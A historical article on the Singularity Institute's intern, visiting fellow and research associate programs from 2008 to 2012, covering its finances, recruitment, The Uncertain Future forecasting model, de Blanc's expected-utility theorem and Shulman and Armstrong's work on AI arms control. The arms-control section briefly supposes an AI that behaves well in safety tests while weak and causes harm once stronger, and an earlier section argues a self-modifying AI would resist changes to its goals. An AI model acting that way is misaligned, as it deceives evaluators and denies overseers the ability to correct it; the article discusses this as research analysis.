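# Singularity Institute visiting fellows and research associate programs, 2008–2012

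## The Institute and its need for recruits

Between 2008 and 2012 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in California, ran several programs that brought volunteers together to work on the risks of advanced AI. It started with summer interns, then hosted visiting fellows, who volunteered for between a week and several months and lived and worked in a shared house, first in Santa Clara and later in Berkeley. The Institute covered their room and board but usually paid no stipend. In summer 2011 a ten-week residential course in reasoning replaced the fellowships, and that same year the Institute began appointing outside researchers as unpaid research associates. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

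The Institute looked for volunteers because it had a very large aim, little money and hardly any staff.

### What the Institute was trying to do

The aim rested on the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and main researcher, traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. If engineers built a machine that was better than they were at designing machines, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the process might run far past human ability before anyone had time to react. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a program that could start such a process. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a reference entry on a group blog that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source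 code without human help. Such a program might begin with very little intelligence, so much would depend on its starting conditions.

The most important of these conditions is the program's goals. Yudkowsky has used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can foresee what the pill would do. By the same reasoning, an AI that can rewrite itself will avoid any change that would give it different goals, whether its current goals are good or bad. Developers would therefore have to get the goals right before the intelligence explosion begins. The Institute uses the term "Friendly AI" for a very capable AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity.

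The Gandhi argument is informal and hard to turn into mathematics. The standard models of a rational agent fail when the agent reasons about altering the part of itself that does the reasoning. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable in the system, then the system can already prove the statement. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and an AI that had to approve its own successor by proof would meet the same difficulty. Such problems were a large part of why Yudkowsky wanted mathematicians.

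People around the Institute used "existential risk" to mean any risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Several technologies might pose such a risk, but the Institute concentrated on AI because its staff thought an intelligence explosion with the wrong goals would be among the worst. They also thought that one with the right goals might help people deal with the other risks.

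### Founders, staff and money

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the Institute's founding to 27 July 2000. The founders were Yudkowsky, then 20, and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. On its tax forms, the Institute described its purpose as to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In its first years it operated mostly over the internet and relied on donations from transhumanists and futurists, according to the April 2011 version of Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute*. Work on an early project, a programming language called Flare meant to suit a seed AI, began in 2001 and ended in 2003 as Yudkowsky turned to the theory of Friendliness.

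The Institute had little money in early 2004. Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director that March, sent its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, to SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superintelligence (Emerson, 2004). The bulletin listed the donations for March and April: one gift of $7,000, one of $1,200, two of $200, and monthly payments from five people totaling $280. The Institute was trying to raise a $10,000 matching fund, and Emerson wrote that all of it would go toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

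Two events under Emerson changed the Institute's scale. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. A year later Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 in donations from others and joined the board of advisors. The best account of the Institute's finances after that is *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong reader's review of its tax filings. The reviewer had no tie to the Institute and had never given to it, but decided to donate by the end of the review. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Their combined $323,000 was most of that year's public support. The reviewer found that the Institute depended heavily on a few large donors rather than the broad base of small ones they had expected. Even with the large gifts, the Institute did not have enough in reserve to run for a year without new donations.

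The Institute spent much of its money on the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI and related technologies that it founded with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006. The 2007 Summit cost about $102,000, close to a third of what the three large donors gave that year. Entry was free until 2008, and the conference first ran a surplus in 2010. The Summit made the Institute better known but did not produce research on Friendly AI.

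The staff around 2008 was correspondingly small. Yudkowsky was a research fellow, which meant a researcher on the Institute's payroll, not a visiting fellow. He no longer lived on a subsistence wage by then. The 2009 filing listed his pay as $95,000, but he told the reviewer that the payroll company had mistakenly counted his first month of 2010 in 2009, so a normal year would be about $88,000. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, held the title of director of research from 2007, but according to Timelines, his work for the Institute was limited to OpenCog, an open-source AI project. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog in the summer of 2008, funded by Google's Summer of Code. Timelines lists them separately from the Institute's own summer intern program, which began the same year.

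Emerson left in early 2009, and on 16 February Michael Vassar announced that he was the Institute's new president. He held the post until he left in 2012 to found a medical advice company, so the visiting fellows program ran entirely during his presidency. The Institute also suffered its worst financial loss of the period while he was president. In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, who had started as an intern two months earlier, discovered that money was missing. The Institute reported a theft of $118,803 for the year, nearly as much as Thiel's 2007 gift. In December it hired her as chief compliance officer.

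### The search for programmers

For most of its first decade, the Institute had one kind of recruit in mind, the programmer. Timelines notes that in April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". A year later it had the director but almost no programmers. Emerson reported two confirmed members of the future development team, one of whom was Yudkowsky. The bulletin described the design for the AI as "close to completion", but the Institute's policy was not to start building until it could show that the result would be good for humanity, and the theory needed for that was far from finished. In the meantime, it wanted to assemble the team. The bulletin sent interested readers to a web page of team requirements, which Yudkowsky had titled "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer".

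Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, quotes passages of that page in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017). He dates it to 2003, while a LessWrong commenter put it at about 2002. Yudkowsky wrote that some tasks might be separable from the deep problems of AI, which could leave "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses". Competition for those slots would be very tight, and everyone else on the team would have to be a genius. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would not hold one against an applicant forever. He wrote that much of the text was "for the express purpose of scaring people away", since the people he would eventually hire would not need to read all of it. Readers who were neither geniuses nor outstanding programmers could still help by giving money.

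The Institute set the bar so high because, if a mistake in the first self-improving AI could not be undone, a mediocre programmer on the team would be worse than an unfilled position. But the same page was the Institute's main public statement of whom it wanted, and many of its readers did not plan to write the final code.

Yudkowsky had more success finding people through his writing. In the 2003 message he also mentioned a book on human rationality that might attract the programmers he needed. After years of trying to interest others in Friendly AI, he came to think that he first had to teach the habits of thought on which the argument depended. He did this in a long series of essays on reasoning, cognitive bias, science and the mind, which readers call the Sequences. He wrote most of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006, and finished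 them in April 2009. In February 2009 he used them as the founding material of LessWrong, where anyone could post and comment. In a summary of its work in 2009, which Timelines quotes, the Institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and noted that many visiting fellows had first come across the Institute there.

By the end of 2009 the Institute had a growing audience that took its ideas seriously, and an old web page on which it told most of those people they were not wanted. This conflict came up in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a recruiting post that Anna Salamon, a research fellow, published on LessWrong at the start of December. She wrote that the Institute had learned from experience that "more than one brilliant, capable person" had never got in touch for fear of not being good enough.

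Several readers replied that the "Seed AI Programmer" page was to blame. One had taken its message to be "only the cool kids can play with us". Others thought the Institute had a use only for donors and programmers, and one wrote that almost everyone they had discussed it with outside the Institute had the same impression. The page always reminded another reader of Reid Barton, who won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although this reader supposed that Yudkowsky had meant to set the minimum somewhat lower. The plan to write the most important program in history in Java also drew some mockery. One reader whom the page had discouraged had since heard from people at the Institute that there might be something useful to do after all, and applied that same day.

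Two people who had already spent the summer of 2009 with the Institute described similar doubts, though neither mentioned the page. A software developer from Sweden had worried about not being "anywhere near talented enough" to contribute, but found on arrival that this was no obstacle. The developer's biggest regret was having read along in silence for so long. The other person had gone as an intern and later returned as a volunteer.

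Everyone in the discussion had stayed interested enough to read a recruiting notice years later, so we can't tell from it how many useful people the page had driven away for good. The complaints do agree with what Salamon had seen in dealing with applicants, and Yudkowsky did not dispute them. He answered that the page was for people who wanted to be on the final programming team, for which he still had olympiad-level talent in mind, and that it had never described what it took to work for the Institute "in any capacity whatsoever". He was certain that the page needed updating and had not looked at it in a long while.

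The page continued to harm the Institute's reputation. In 2017 a machine learning researcher told Kaufman that a crank had clearly written it, and Kaufman admitted that he had at first taken it for a parody of Yudkowsky. When Kaufman asked him about it, Yudkowsky compared the page to an old scientific paper that its author would no longer write but does not retract.

### The programs in order

Salamon's call was for the people the page had left out. She asked for writers, organizers and web programmers as well as mathematicians, and also sent the notice to the old SL4 list as *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*. The program had started to take shape earlier, when the Institute brought in summer interns in 2008 and fifteen LessWrong readers spent the summer of 2009 in a big house in Santa Clara.

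Staff and later writers have classified that second summer differently. Salamon presented the rolling fellowships as a "new and better version" of it. In the next recruiting post, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), the Institute dated the fellows program to June 2009. *SIAI—An Examination* also dates the Visiting Fellows Program to 2009, and the intern program to 2008. The same fifteen people therefore appear as interns in some accounts and as the first fellows in others. The table lists them as summer interns and starts the fellowships with the December call. Its Boot Camp entry follows the Institute's announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp*, where the Institute said that after more than a year of fellowships it would "try something different" that summer.

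| Date | Program | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2008 | Summer interns | First summer program |
| Summer 2009 | Summer interns, later also called Summer Fellows or Visiting Fellows | Fifteen people in a house in Santa Clara |
| From December 2009 | Visiting fellows | Applications all year; stays of a week to several months; room, board and airfare but usually no stipend |
| Late 2010 | Visiting fellows | Move from Santa Clara to Berkeley |
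| Summer 2011 | Rationality Boot Camp | Ten-week residential course in place of the summer fellowships |
| From 2011 | Research associates | Unpaid affiliation for outside researchers, with some conference travel paid |

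## The summer interns of 2008 and 2009

### The 2008 interns

Almost nothing is known for certain about the first summer program. *SIAI—An Examination* lists the start of a summer intern program in 2008 among the Institute's milestones. Timelines repeats the date and cites only that review. Neither source gives the interns' names, number, lodging or work. The tax filings don't provide these details either, because the Institute filed the short version of the return for 2008 and grouped the costs of several programs under one heading in other years. The reviewer urged it to itemize them.

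The eleven OpenCog interns whom Google paid that summer were students from around the world, according to Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008). Mentors from OpenCog and a related project called OpenBiomind supervised them. The most successful projects seemed to be those that worked on a piece of the software small enough to finish in a summer. The reviewer's "summer intern program" may have been this group. The separate entries in Timelines are only weak evidence that there were two groups, because they come from different sources.

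The Institute also had its own project in 2008, The Uncertain Future, a web application for forecasting when advanced AI and other technologies might arrive. The Institute funded it from early 2008, according to *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011), an announcement by Thomas McCabe, one of the developers. Much of the development seems to date from the summer of 2008. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented the application in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* at a conference in Spain on 2–4 July 2009, too early for the 2009 interns to have done most of the work. The title page lists Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Michael Anissimov under the Institute's name, and McCabe and Rolf Nelson as visiting fellows. McCabe and Nelson may therefore have been interns in 2008, but this is a guess from the dates. The title page uses the name that the Institute adopted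 in 2013, so the label "visiting fellows" is probably a later addition and may refer to a later stay.

If the Institute ran its own summer program in 2008, it was probably small and informal, and even people who followed the Institute seem to have hardly noticed it. In spring 2009 a LessWrong reader who had once tried to volunteer for Yudkowsky listed everything they knew to be on the Institute's schedule: Michael Vassar's appointment as president, the Summer of Code projects and LessWrong itself. Salamon did not correct the list by adding earlier interns, and she wrote of a summer group as something that might happen.

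### The spring 2009 call

Vassar opened his presidency in February with a blog post, MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), which asked prospective volunteers to write to him instead of Emerson. By spring Salamon was doing the first round of screening. Her LessWrong post *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* invited readers to spend the summer working on projects in the San Francisco Bay Area, with some possibility of staying on. LessWrong had banned discussion of AI until after April, but she exempted the post because it was urgent. She wrote that the Institute was still "seeing who's out there and brainstorming possibilities", although by then a summer project looked likely.

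Her list of useful traits began with "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", but most of the others were more practical. She wanted people who had published academic papers and knew how journals and grant applications worked, people who could learn a new field quickly, good writers and marketers, people who had organized large events, and people who could "get mundane stuff done in a reliable manner". She also welcomed programmers, but to write software other than AI, such as web applications for forecasting. This was very different from Yudkowsky's page for seed AI programmers. Applicants needed only one of the skills, but they had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk.

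Salamon wrote that promising young people would get special consideration, but that the Institute was mostly looking for older people with "actual past success". It does not seem to have recruited many such people. The two participants who left the fullest accounts were a graduate student and a programmer with less than a year in the software industry.

Readers applied by emailing Salamon to explain why they were interested and what they could do, with some evidence. They could also suggest projects. Her own suggestions included making better forecasts of AI, with wide probability ranges and taking account of research on cognitive bias, and helping to write or test rationality courses. She also wanted papers that would start an academic literature on the risks of AI. These papers might cover how fast an AI would improve once it started, the economics of AI software, or how many of the goal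 systems that could easily arise would be foreign to human values.

Few readers replied in public, but the thread is a poor measure of interest because people applied by email. The reader who had once tried to volunteer asked what the hurry was and whether the Institute had any new projects. In their view, its last useful output was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Salamon answered that students were free in the summer, which was coming soon. She pointed to her list and said there would be new projects if a group of interns came together.

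### Who came

Salamon later wrote, in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, that fifteen "Less Wrongers" had gathered in the Santa Clara house with whiteboards and a set of projects. It is unclear whether she counted herself and other staff. The Institute put biographies of the group on its website. Mike Blume's, for example, described him as a doctoral student in experimental particle physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of California, Irvine. Kaj Sotala, a visiting fellow in 2010 who blogged as xuenay, quoted Blume's biography at the start of an interview with him in *Travel diary, days 38-47*.

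The other names in the table come from papers and from what participants wrote or said afterwards. Some of this evidence is weak. A person who worked on a paper with an intern may have worked elsewhere, and "fellow" could mean either a guest or a staff member, since the Institute's list of papers and talks by its fellows in 2009 included Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel.

| Person | Standing | Link with the 2009 group |
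|---|---|---|
| Anna Salamon | Staff | Screened the applicants and lived or worked at the house |
| Steve Rayhawk | Staff | Traveled with Salamon to meet LessWrong readers |
| Michael Anissimov | Staff, media director | Co-wrote the forecasting paper |
| Mike Blume | Guest | Spent the summer at the house |
| Henrik Jonsson | Guest | Co-wrote a paper with Carl Shulman; probably the Swedish developer described below |
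| Steven Kaas and Andrew Hay | Probably guests | Worked on a paper with Blume that summer |
| Nick Tarleton | Probably a guest | Worked on papers with the Swedish developer |
| Carl Shulman | Staff or guest | Worked on papers with the Swedish developer |
| Peter de Blanc | Visiting fellow | Wrote a paper in 2009 |
| Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson | Visiting fellows | Co-wrote the forecasting paper |
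| Justin (surname not given) | Probably a guest | Had a driving license when Blume arrived |

That makes thirteen names, so at least two of the fifteen are missing, even if everyone in the table was there and Salamon's count included the staff. If she counted only guests, at least five are missing. At the Singularity Summit that October, the host introduced Salamon as one of the latest additions to the research staff.

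When Blume arrived, the house had one car, a manual, and only Salamon could drive it. Of the others, apparently only Justin had a license. Blume learned to drive so that he could help, and got his license at 24, the only age on record.

### Mike Blume and the one-in-a-thousand argument

Blume came to the Institute through Yudkowsky's essays. A roommate recommended the web comic XKCD, which led him to Reddit, where people were posting Yudkowsky's articles from Overcoming Bias. Blume still considered himself a Christian, and the articles made him very uncomfortable. He told Sotala that he had already thought through the arguments about God but had put the question aside, because atheism frightened him and a better argument for Christianity might still come along. The essays on self-deception persuaded him that he already knew the answer. At this stage he was only vaguely aware that Yudkowsky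 worked on AI.

When LessWrong opened, he began posting there, mostly questions, such as how to raise children to be rational and how honest to be with people who wish us harm. He became one of the site's more highly ranked authors. Then Salamon, passing through Santa Barbara with Rayhawk, proposed a meetup. The next day she talked with him about existential risk. As he remembered it a year later, she argued that because billions of lives were at stake, a person with one chance in a thousand of making the difference would do as much good as someone who was sure to save millions. He went to the physics office, asked for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara.

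The calculation multiplies the number of lives by the change in the probability of saving them. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009. If one person's work makes it more likely by one in a thousand that they all survive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.001 × 6.8 billion = 6.8 million.

The conclusion does not depend much on the exact probability. At one in a million the answer is still 6,800 lives, and at one in a billion it is about seven. Including everyone who might be born later would make these numbers larger.

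The argument depends on treating a small chance of saving everyone as equal to the certainty of saving a small fraction of them. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the volunteer changes nothing. Someone who accepts all the figures might still prefer to save fewer people for certain, and most people weigh their own gambles that way. Relying on expected values is also a problem when the stakes are this large, because the same multiplication would favor almost any project that promised to save the world, unless someone could show that its chance of success was very close to zero.

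The probability is harder to defend than the multiplication. It has to be the amount by which one more person improves the odds, which is much smaller than the chance that the whole effort succeeds. In the interview, Blume said that people smarter than him put the chance of human extinction at something like 60%. If so, a volunteer who lowered that chance by 0.1 percentage points would remove one six-hundredth of the entire risk, and fifteen volunteers would bring it down to 58.5%. That is a great deal to expect from fifteen people, even if they spent their whole careers on it. Salamon thought one person could matter so much because, as she wrote the next year in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, the number of people working on the problem was "frighteningly small". This makes a large effect per person more plausible, but only if the work reduces the risk at all.

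The Institute's work might even increase the risk of a large AI accident. A reader of the 2010 post imagined that its warnings could lead to rules that prevented small accidents, and that people would then grow complacent until a large one happened, whereas an early "AI Chernobyl" might have frightened governments into effective regulation. The volunteer's one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome would then include some chance of making it worse, which would have to be subtracted from the chance of making it better. Another reader conceded that the Institute could not guarantee success, but thought that a good outcome would be luck unless someone took responsibility for the problem, and that nobody else came close to doing so. This is a good reason for someone to work on the problem, but it doesn't show how much a physics student would add.

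Blume could have spent a summer in Santa Clara without accepting all of this. A leave of absence can be reversed, and even a much smaller chance might have seemed worth a few months away from physics. But he did not go back, and in 2010 he told Sotala that he was "not really a PhD student anymore". He had gone into physics for the sake of knowledge and still loved that ideal, but had decided that other things had to come first.

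### The Swedish developer

The Swedish software developer who had doubted his own talent described his summer in the comments on Salamon's December call. He had a background in computer science but less than a year of industry experience. He spent five weeks with the group during the vacation from his day job.

He worked on the website for the Singularity Summit, continued developing The Uncertain Future and helped Shulman and Tarleton with papers. He also read many books and papers, played games, took trips to San Francisco and discussed unusual versions of decision theory. He still thought he was far less talented than most of the others, but he could persist with a project and knew how to build software. He thought motivation and interest mattered most in applicants, and that they did not need to agree with the Institute because the group would discuss any disagreement thoroughly.

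Both men had followed the discussion online before they met anyone from the Institute. Salamon gave Blume a reason to leave what he was doing, while the developer needed to go to find out that he was good enough. Their enthusiasm may not be typical, since both stayed or came back, and people who had a disappointing summer had less reason to write about it under a recruiting post.

### How the group divided the work, and who stayed

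Participants seem to have found their jobs mostly by trying different kinds of work. Blume started on a paper with Kaas and Hay. He learned some economics and enjoyed the mathematical modeling, but concluded that there was little point in specializing in papers when people like Kaas were much more productive at writing them. He had always liked computers, so he took on technical support for the house. The developer divided his time between code and papers. Another intern was back at the house by December and mostly writing, including academic papers.

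These three accounts only partly match Salamon's spring list of projects. The interns worked on forecasting and papers, as she had hoped, but none of the three mentioned the courses in rationality. They also described a good deal of ordinary work for the Institute that was not on her list, such as the Summit website. Some of the projects were finished by the time the developer left, and others were still going in December.

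By then at least three of the summer's interns were still at the house or had returned to it. Blume had never left. He now called himself the house librarian and was cataloging the group's books by scanning their barcodes with a webcam. The developer had come back from Sweden in November, mainly to look for a programming job in the Bay Area, and seemed to have found one. He planned to donate part of his pay and wanted to live close enough to keep working on the Institute's projects.

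## What the 2009 group produced

*SIAI—An Examination* reproduces the Institute's list of five papers and five talks by its fellows for 2009. Staff gave all the talks. Salamon gave three, and Yudkowsky and Goertzel gave one each at the Singularity Summit. The summer's guests are listed only for papers. Some guests also worked on The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website introduced in one of the papers.

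### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future* was a website that took a user's beliefs about computers, brain science and a few other matters and calculated from them how likely human-level AI was by each future date. It ran in the web page as a Java applet. Three staff members and two visiting fellows presented the paper about it at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in July. In December, Salamon still listed editing and publicizing the website among the current projects in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*.

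Rayhawk and colleagues distrusted the two usual ways of forecasting AI. People who extend a trend, such as the falling price of computing, go wrong when the conditions behind it change. Experts who describe one scenario in detail tend to become too sure of it, because vivid stories seem more likely than they are. Kurzweil, for example, published specific predictions about AI in 2005 without attaching probabilities to them. Even the most likely scenario can be improbable as a whole. One with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about a 33% chance of happening. Many users of the site assigned less than half of their total probability to the scenario they had thought of as the main one.

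The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined human-level AI as a program that could solve problems, make plans and achieve goals in the real world about as competently as a person. It did not have to be conscious or have a sense of humor. The developers distinguished two ways of building one. "Neuromorphic" AI would be a software copy of the human brain, detailed enough to be intelligent even if its programmers did not fully understand how it worked. Non-neuromorphic AI would be based on a theory of intelligence.

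| Input | What the user estimated |
|---|---|
| Possibility | Whether any non-biological human-level AI can exist in principle |
| Moore's law | How long the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling about every two years |
| Brain-simulation hardware | How much computing power a neuromorphic AI needs |
| Neuroscience | When brain scanning and understanding will be good enough to copy a brain |
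| Non-neuromorphic AI | When researchers will build an AI without copying the brain |
| Catastrophe | How likely a nuclear war or similar disaster is to interrupt progress |
| Intelligence amplification | Whether methods such as embryo selection will produce more capable researchers |

The user answered the first question with a single probability and most of the others with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the unknown quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution suits someone whose uncertainty about a number spans several powers of ten, and it also results from multiplying many independent factors. For dates, the site used the logarithm of the number of years since 1950.

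Next to each question, the site showed what experts had written, with a button that loaded the developers' interpretation of an expert's view. The developers turned Kurzweil's prediction of convincing brain simulations by 2029 into a narrow curve centered on that year, with about two-thirds of the probability between 2022 and 2037. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had guessed that AI might take five years or 500. His curve was centered near 2150, with the middle two-thirds of the probability running from about 2076 to 2266.

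### How the site calculated a date

The site combined users' answers in a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net specifies which variables directly affect which others, and by how much. In the continuous-time version, a variable can change at any moment. The developers fixed the structure in advance, and users supplied the numbers.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the inputs combine for one date, 2050. Suppose a user thinks that simulating a brain takes 10^17 operations per second, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and expects an affordable computer in 2050 to perform 1.8 × 10^17. That is a quarter of a standard deviation above the central estimate, so the computer has about a 60% chance of being fast enough. The user also thinks there is a 50% chance that neuroscience will be ready by then. The chance of a neuromorphic AI by 2050, provided that human-level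 AI is possible at all, is

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Suppose the user gives non-neuromorphic AI a 30% chance as well. The chance that at least one of the two approaches has worked is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51.

Finally, the user is 90% sure that human-level AI is possible and 90% sure that no catastrophe will happen before 2050:

0.51 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41.

Repeating this for every year produces a curve that rises from near zero toward some final value. The real model ran until it reached AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070. It also let intelligence amplification speed up AI research, which the example leaves out.

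Every multiplication here assumes that the inputs are independent, and the developers admitted that they are not. For instance, if a brain copy has to include every neuron, it will need both faster computers and better scanners. If the two requirements in the example were always hard together or easy together, the chance of a neuromorphic AI would rise from 30% to 50%, and the final answer from 41% to 53%, even though the user's estimates stayed the same. General overoptimism about technology would link the inputs in the same way, and the true curve would then have more probability on very early dates and on long stagnation than the site reported.

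Another problem with the expert buttons was that they put a column of other people's numbers right beside the question, and people's guesses drift toward any number they have just seen. The developers themselves warned that users who started from the site's defaults would probably adjust them too little. They advised users to widen their distributions and to take the questionnaire more than once.

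The paper doesn't forecast when AI will arrive or test whether the site improved anyone's predictions. Rayhawk and colleagues called the site an early trial. It was probably most useful in arguments. If two people who disagree about the date of human-level AI both fill in the questionnaire, they may find that they agree about hardware and disagree only about neuroscience, which they can then discuss.

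### De Blanc's theorem

The most technical paper on the list was Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), which he posted online in July. The Institute counted him as a visiting fellow, although he gave his affiliation as the mathematics department of Temple University. The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total. De Blanc proved that for a very general kind of agent this total may not exist.

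The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment sends back a perception that depends on all the agent's actions so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. Once the policy and the environment are fixed, so is the entire infinite sequence of perceptions, and the utility function assigns a number to that sequence. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so the expected utility of a policy p is a sum over the possible environments q:

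EU(p) = Σ P(q) × U(p, q).

Here P(q) is the probability of environment q given what the agent has seen, and U(p, q) is the utility of the perceptions that p would receive in q. De Blanc assumed that the agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, and that a program can calculate a minimum for each probability. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964, and Marcus Hutter used one in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent.

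The theorem concerns utility functions with no upper limit for which a program can find, given any number, perceptions guaranteed to be worth more than that number. De Blanc proved that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility function also has no lower limit, expected utility is always undefined.

A simple case shows how a sum of this kind can fail. Suppose the first environment has probability 1/2 and utility 2, the next has probability 1/4 and utility 4, the next 1/8 and 8, and so on. Each environment adds 1, so the sum grows forever. De Blanc proved that an agent can't prevent this kind of failure by making the probabilities shrink faster, because no computable rate of shrinking is fast enough.

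The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. For a list of all programs, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B(n) exceeds any function a computer can calculate for infinitely many n. For each program on the list, de Blanc constructed an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far, runs the program, and then shows the agent perceptions whose utility is at least the program's output. A computer can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each such environment, so the growth of B ensures that the utility exceeds one divided by the probability for infinitely many of them. Each of these contributes at least 1 to the sum, so the sum cannot settle on a finite value.

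What happens in these environments doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can't escape by choosing a better policy. A sensible plan has no higher expected utility than an absurd one.

De Blanc listed four ways to avoid the problem. The simplest is a bounded utility function, since a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 100 can never exceed 100. The drawback is that, near the limit, further good outcomes add almost no utility. Salamon's argument to Blume treated value as proportional to the number of lives saved. A high enough limit would barely change her arithmetic for 6.8 billion people, but the total would eventually stop growing as future generations were added.

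The agent could also consider fewer environments, but it would then assign zero probability to some computable ones, and no evidence could raise that probability. A third possibility is a utility function that no program can calculate, though this would be impractical for anyone building the agent. In de Blanc's example, the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit but has a finite expected value.

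The last way to avoid the theorem is to let utility depend on the world instead of on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc thought his assumption about perceptions was perhaps the most questionable in the paper, because such an agent is like a person who cares about seeing their family but not about the family itself. He thought a similar argument might still cover some utility functions that depend on the world.

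Much of the result predated the summer program. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc had already used the same kind of proof for an agent that puts one number into an unknown function and whose utility depends on the output. He showed that a computable utility function has finite expected utilities only if it is bounded. In 2009 he extended this to an agent that acts repeatedly.

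Real AI systems consider only a limited set of hypotheses, so their sums are finite. But a version of the problem can remain, because one very unlikely hypothesis with a huge payoff may still outweigh all the others. The theorem was a warning for Friendly AI research that even an ideal reasoner needs a carefully chosen utility function before it can make any decision.

Researchers still study which utility functions an agent like AIXI can use. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem, a utility function for which no policy is best. The agent gains by eventually taking a certain action, but always gains more by waiting one more step. The paper avoids this by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that its value settles as the agent sees more of its history. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and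 perceptions in each cycle, such a function is also bounded, which avoids de Blanc's problem as well.

### Arms control

Carl Shulman, who may have been staff or a guest that summer, wrote or co-wrote the other three papers. He presented one of them, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009), at the July conference. It is about whether governments could slow down an intelligence explosion. Several writers had called for regulation that would give people more time to make AI safe. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rules, and some of them cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

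He developed the argument two years later in an extended abstract with Stuart Armstrong, who then worked at InhibOx. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought that a small lead would matter far more with AI than it had with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and countries that were years behind still caught up. But if AIs take over AI research, progress may become much faster for whoever has them. If it became fifty times as fast, to use an invented figure, a country with a six-month lead would be 25 years ahead by ordinary standards before its rivals started. That might be enough to disarm even rivals with nuclear weapons.

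This depends on the leader keeping its technology to itself. Shulman and Armstrong mentioned that Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb in 1949. A rival that stole a working AI might close the gap at once, so they planned to compare how fast the technology would improve inside one country with how fast it would spread to others.

They also thought that developing AI would be more dangerous than developing the bomb. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might set fire to the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. Political leaders therefore never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of destroying everyone in order to get a decisive weapon, and we don't know what they would have done. With AI, leaders may face that decision. A program could behave well during safety tests, while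 it was weak, and cause great harm once it was stronger. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while most of the benefit of finishing first would go to one country. Each country would then have a reason to take more risk than it would want the others to take, and the most careless or optimistic would tend to lead.

For these reasons countries would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but the AI treaty would also be harder to enforce. A bomb needs rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor people and computers throughout every country that signed. Other countries can punish a government that secretly builds a bomb, but a government that secretly started an intelligence explosion might soon be too strong to punish. An outright ban would also mean giving up the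 economic and medical benefits of AI.

Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might solve the problem. If these systems gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those countries could enforce safety rules on everyone and take the later steps slowly. This is the weakest part of the argument because it relies on the winners of a reckless race becoming careful and fair afterwards. Shulman and Armstrong themselves list permanent totalitarianism in the same abstract as one possible result of a national monopoly on AI.

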